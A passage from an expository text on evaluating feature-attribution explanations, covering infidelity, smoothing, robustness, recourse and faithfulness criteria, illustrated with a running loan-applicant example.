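Smoothing halves Ana's infidelity for a fall of 1, because a fall that large would make her credit history the lower number. For a fall of 0.05, the gradient is already exact, so smoothing can only make the explanation less faithful. The constant explanation does about as well as SmoothGrad for Ana, so testing only applicants like her wouldn't reveal the constant explanation's flaw.

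The choice of $I$ partly determines which method has the lowest infidelity. Yeh and colleagues show that the gradient minimises infidelity for tiny changes to single features, while Shapley values (after dividing each score by the feature's value) minimise it when groups of features drawn from a particular distribution are set to zero. A method may therefore score well only because the evaluator chose an $I$ that suits it.

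Bhatt and colleagues use a correlation instead. They replace a random set $S$ of features with baseline values $\bar{x}_S$ and check whether the scores of those features track the drop in output:

$$\mu_F(f, g; x) = \mathrm{corr}_S\Big(\sum_{i \in S} g(f, x)_i,\; f(x) - f(x_{[x_S = \bar{x}_S]})\Big).$$

Suppose replacing three features one at a time lowers the output by 3, 2 and 1. An attribution of (6, 4, 2) has a correlation of 1 with these drops, although every score is twice the actual drop. Its mean squared error is 4.67, compared with 0.67 for an attribution of (2, 2, 2), which has no defined correlation because its scores don't vary. Yeh and colleagues avoid penalising an explanation for the scale of its scores by first multiplying it by the number that minimises its infidelity.

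### When smoothing lowers infidelity

If an explanation changes much more than the model's behavior between two similar inputs, it must be wrong for at least one of them. If income falls by 1, the gradients predict a drop of 1 for Ana and 0 for Ben, while the actual drops are 1.0 and 0.9. The predictions differ by 1 and the actual drops by only 0.1, so at least one prediction must be off by 0.45 or more, and Ben's is off by 0.9. Yeh and colleagues prove a general version of this argument, which is a good reason to expect that some instability is error.

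They also prove a theorem about smoothing. Write $a(x) = f(x) - f(x - I)$ for the actual drop in output, and $p(z) = I^\top g(f, z)$ for the drop that the explanation at a noisy copy $z$ predicts. The theorem uses two constants:

$$C_1 = \max_x \frac{\mathbb{E}[(a(z) - a(x))^2]}{\mathbb{E}[(p(z) - a(x))^2]}, \qquad C_2 = \max_x \frac{\mathbb{E}_I\big[(\mathbb{E}_z[p(z)] - a(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}[(p(z) - a(x))^2]}.$$

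$C_1$ is small if the model responds to $I$ in nearly the same way at all the noisy copies, while the explanations at those copies make large errors. $C_2$ is the share of the squared error that remains after averaging, so it is small if some copies predict too much and others too little. The smoothed explanation then satisfies

$$\mathrm{INFD}(g_\sigma, f, x) \le \frac{C_2}{1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}}\; \mathbb{E}_z\big[\mathrm{INFD}(g, f, z)\big].$$

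For example, if $C_1 = 0.01$ and $C_2 = 0.4$, the smoothed explanation's infidelity is at most half the average infidelity of the explanations it combines. The theorem guarantees an improvement on that average only if $C_2$ is below $1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}$.

The theorem allows $C_1$ up to 0.71, but this is a mistake, because the right-hand side is negative above 0.25 and a mean squared error can't be negative. The proof drops a helpful term. Keeping it changes the denominator to $(1 - \sqrt{C_1})^2$, which works for any $C_1$ below 1.

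Yeh and colleagues give an example in which smoothing makes an explanation more faithful. Their model roughly outputs the mean of two features but rises in steps, so its gradient alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1). At (20, 11.9) the output is 16 and the gradient is (1, 0), which predicts that raising the second feature has no effect, but raising it to 15.9 increases the output to 18. A heavily smoothed gradient is close to (0.5, 0.5) and predicts that increase almost exactly.

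Ana's small fall of 0.05 is the unfavourable case. Her gradient differs from those at some noisy copies because the model responds differently there, so $C_1$ is close to 1 and the theorem gives no useful guarantee. Even when its condition holds, the theorem compares the smoothed explanation with an average over the copies, so infidelity can still rise at an input where the original explanation was unusually accurate.

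The table gives infidelity before and after smoothing, from the same experiments as the sensitivity figures for SmoothGrad.

| Explanation function | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 4.12, 1.84 | | |
| Integrated gradients, before multiplying by the input | 2.75, 1.52 | | |
| Guided backpropagation | 4.13, 1.84 | | |
| Gradient times input | 2.38, 1.89 | 15.99, 13.94 | 0.25, 0.24 |
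| Integrated gradients | 1.88, 1.72 | 16.03, 15.90 | 0.24, 0.23 |
| Guided backpropagation times input | 2.38, 1.88 | 15.99, 13.93 | 0.15, 0.15 |

Smoothing lowered infidelity in 11 of the 12 comparisons and left it unchanged in the other. The reductions were 45% to 55% in the first three rows but at most 21% in the rest. So moderate smoothing didn't make the explanations less faithful here, at least by this measure.

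But the most faithful explanation wasn't always stable. Yeh and colleagues also computed the attribution that minimises infidelity when square patches are removed from the image. On ImageNet, it had an infidelity of only 0.04 but a max sensitivity of 1.33, the highest of the methods they tested on that dataset.

They also tested whether lower infidelity helps people. They trained one model to classify pictures of birds and frogs using only the image, and another using only a caption beside it. Sixteen people tried to work out from explanations which part each model used. Smoothing the gradient lowered infidelity from 0.55 to 0.38, but people's accuracy only rose from 47% to 50%, the same as guessing. With the explanation that minimised infidelity, their accuracy was 88%. Each accuracy figure comes from only 32 answers, but the increase to 88% is too large to be chance.

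### When robustness costs faithfulness

Tan and Tian (2023) are less optimistic in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*. They prove that an explanation's robustness depends on the model's robustness, so a robust model has robust explanations without smoothing. Smoothing other models with a kernel makes their explanations strictly more robust but may make them less faithful.

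This seems to conflict with the results of Yeh and colleagues, but the two papers measure faithfulness differently. According to *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024), Tan and Tian's measure is equivalent to matching the model's gradient if the perturbations are Gaussian and the distance is Euclidean. If the target is the gradient at the input, the plain gradient gets a perfect score, and any smoothing that changes it lowers that score by definition. Yeh and colleagues use large changes to the input, and the gradient can be a poor guide to their effects. Both results hold for Ana, whose smoothed explanation is more faithful for a fall of 1 and less faithful for a fall of 0.05.

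*Is your explanation stable?* similarly reports that its stabilised explanations did slightly worse on some standard faithfulness measures but significantly better on the paper's own robust versions of those measures.

### Explanations that guide action

Ana may care more about getting the loan than about predicting her score. Advice on how to change a decision is called recourse. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) require an attribution to point towards a change that is within the person's reach and improves the outcome enough, whenever such a change exists. They prove that for some continuous models, no attribution method can meet this requirement and also be continuous, meaning free of jumps.

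Their one-feature example is $f(x) = x^2$. Suppose a user can change $x$ by at most 2 and wants the output to rise by at least 1. The argument has four steps:

1. If $x$ is below −0.75, only moving left works, so the score must be negative.
2. If $x$ is above 0.75, only moving right works, so the score must be positive.
3. A continuous score therefore has to equal zero somewhere in between.
4. Moving in either direction works there, so a score of zero withholds advice that exists.

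Fokkema and colleagues give the practical example of a website that accepts a profile picture only if the squared difference in brightness between the person and the background is large enough. If the two are equally bright, the user can fix the picture by making the background either lighter or darker. For one such picture, none of the methods they tested, including LIME, SHAP and SmoothGrad, gave usable advice.

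The theorem doesn't apply to every model. In the simplest setting, where the user wants a particular decision and can change any feature, Fokkema and colleagues show that continuous recourse exists if the set of accepted inputs is convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points). The loan model meets this condition, because the bank accepts everyone with at least 5 for both features. The shortest route to a loan is (1.0, 0.9) for Ana and (0.9, 1.0) for Ben, a difference of 0.14. When the shortest route is the explanation, two applicants' explanations never differ by more than their files do. Ana's gradient is less stable than her shortest route and is worse advice, since raising her income alone would never get her the loan.

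The theorem also doesn't concern faithfulness as infidelity measures it. The gradient of $x^2$ is $2x$, which changes smoothly and correctly gives a slope of zero at $x = 0$, but it doesn't show a user there which way to move. The theorem doesn't set a minimum for average sensitivity either, because recourse depends on an attribution's direction and not its length. A method could return −0.001 on one side of zero and 0.001 on the other, with an average sensitivity of at most 0.002. But if the evaluator rescales every attribution to length 1, the jump becomes 2.

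An explanation method can avoid the conflict between recourse and robustness by returning every useful direction, such as "lighten or darken the background", instead of a single attribution. Where that isn't possible, Fokkema and colleagues would put recourse first, which seems right for someone who needs the advice.

### Stable explanations that ignore the model

A method's explanations can vary from image to image and still reveal little about the model. For example, an edge detector returns a different heatmap for every photograph, and slight noise changes the heatmap little, but the detector never uses the model. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues proposed testing for this problem by replacing a network's learned weights with random ones and comparing the explanations before and after. If the explanations look alike, they can't depend much on what the network learned.

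Guided backpropagation failed this test, yet it was the most stable single method on three of the five networks in the ImageNet tests by Decker and colleagues. A bank or hospital that chose methods by stability alone might well have chosen it. However, in the tests by Yeh and colleagues on handwritten digits, it was about as sensitive as the plain gradient.

Yeh and colleagues ran a version of the test on other methods, randomising only the last layer of an image classifier. When they kept the signs of the attributions, the rank correlation between explanations before and after randomisation was at most 0.18. When they dropped the signs, it rose to 0.57 for gradient saliency and 0.62 for SmoothGrad, compared with 0.28 for the explanation that minimised infidelity. Smoothing therefore didn't make the unsigned heatmaps depend more on the model.

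Bhatt and colleagues' results also suggest that stability is a poor substitute for faithfulness. On Iris, gradient saliency was the most stable of six methods but had the lowest faithfulness correlation, 0.14 with a baseline of zeros. On MIMIC, SHAP was the most stable but the least faithful (0.31 with ten features replaced), while DeepLIFT was the least stable and the most faithful (0.84). These are only three datasets, and on the third, Adult, the most stable method ranked in the middle for faithfulness with a baseline of zeros.

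### What averaging hides

Averaging can also make an explanation harder to read. Bhatt and colleagues measure complexity by the entropy of the features' shares of the total score:

$$\mu_C = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{|g_i|}{\sum_j |g_j|}.$$

If one method returns the attribution (−1, 0) and another returns (0, 1), each attribution has a complexity of 0, because all its weight is on one feature. Their average, (−0.5, 0.5), has a complexity of ln 2, or about 0.69, the highest possible with two features. A reader who sees only the average would think the two features matter equally, even though each method put all the weight on a different feature.

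Averaging explanations tends to lower sensitivity but raise complexity. If each method's scores are non-negative and sum to one, the averaged explanation is at least as complex as the weighted average of the methods' complexities.

When attributions have opposite signs, averaging can reverse this effect and give a worse result. Suppose two methods return (1, 0.1) and (−1, 0.1). Both give the first feature 91% of the absolute weight, but their average is (0, 0.1), which gives it none. The average looks simpler than either explanation because it leaves out the feature with the largest attribution in both.

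This affects one of Bhatt and colleagues' algorithms for lowering complexity, which searches among convex combinations of the methods' explanations. A combination can be simpler than its simplest component only if some scores have opposite signs and cancel. On one handwritten digit, the algorithm lowered complexity from 3.69 for the best single method to 3.21, roughly the difference between 40 equally important pixels and 25. At least some of that reduction must come from hiding the methods' disagreement about whether a pixel raises or lowers the output. The algorithm also chooses new weights for each input, so the guarantee on sensitivity, which requires fixed weights, doesn't cover it.

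### Errors the methods share

The best defence of averaging is that each method makes its own errors, which partly cancel. Bhatt and colleagues point out that many gradient-based methods fit to noise, which averaging can reduce. But an error that every method shares stays in the average however many methods the bank adds, just as correlated movements limit how far averaging can reduce sensitivity.

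For Ana, gradient saliency, gradient times input and integrated gradients all give credit history a score of zero, so any average of them does too. This is a large error, because a fall of 1 in her credit history would lower the model's output for her by 0.9. The three methods agree because they all use the same gradients, so their agreement isn't independent evidence.

An explanation method can also share a baseline with the test of its faithfulness. Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, note that if "removing" a pixel means turning it black, explanations favour bright pixels and often miss dark objects, such as a dark-coloured dog. A faithfulness test with the same baseline can't detect the error, because turning a black pixel black doesn't change the output. On the Adult dataset, changing the baseline from zeros to average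 values moved gradient saliency from the least faithful of the six methods (0.30) to the second most faithful (0.53).

### When faithfulness criteria disagree

Even with an agreed baseline, there may be no single most faithful explanation. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares eight criteria and shows that they differ in which inputs they test, what counts as a good response from the model, and how they combine the results. The paper constructs a four-feature model in which a different explanation scores best on each of three common criteria. Sufficiency is the drop in output when only the top two features remain, and comprehensiveness is the drop when those two features are removed.

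| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Shanklin and colleagues argue that no faithfulness criterion is correct in general, because an attribution can be read as a prediction about changes in the output, a ranking of features, or a list of features that are enough to produce the decision. The evaluator has to choose a criterion based on how people will use the explanation.

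They apply this to the notices that US lenders must send to rejected applicants, which have to state the principal reasons accurately. In one of their examples, a short credit history and high credit utilisation together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Delinquency adds 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 each to credit history and utilisation, so a notice with two reasons would list delinquency and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the utilisation would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed reason. If the utilisation figure were a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

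They also argue for comparing the applicant with someone close to the approval standard. For the loan model, that suggests a SHAP baseline of (5, 5) instead of zeros. Ana's scores are then (−0.55, −0.45) and Ben's are (−0.45, −0.55). Each pair adds up to the applicant's shortfall of 1 point, and the two pairs differ by only 0.14, so in this case the more relevant baseline also gives stable explanations.

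Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, propose three principles for any measure of explanation quality. The measure shouldn't favour the same explanation for every input or for every model, and it shouldn't depend on how the model behaves at unrealistic inputs. The first principle guards against rewarding constant explanations, and the second against rewarding methods that ignore the model. The third would exclude a test that sets credit history to zero if no applicant has a credit history of zero.

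The paper's own measure checks how well the top features predict the model's outputs on real data. This avoids unrealistic inputs, but including a feature the model never uses could raise an explanation's score. For example, if education closely tracked income, it would predict the loan model's outputs almost as well as income does, even if the model didn't use it.

### Checks to report with average sensitivity

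No single faithfulness score is enough, but a few checks would catch most of these problems:

- Measure infidelity for changes of the size users care about, and repeat the test with a second baseline. Include a constant explanation, such as the average attribution over the dataset, as a control. A method that barely beats it adds little information about individual applicants.
- Randomise the model's weights and compare the explanations, both with and without signs. For an average, test each component too, since one method that depends on the model can hide another that doesn't.
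- Report how much the methods disagree about each feature before averaging, including any opposite signs.
- If applicants will use the explanation as advice, change the features it names and run the model again. Hsieh and colleagues propose a related test, which looks for the smallest change to the top features alone that alters the prediction. For an explanation that names only Ana's income, no such change exists, because the bank would still refuse her with an income of 10.
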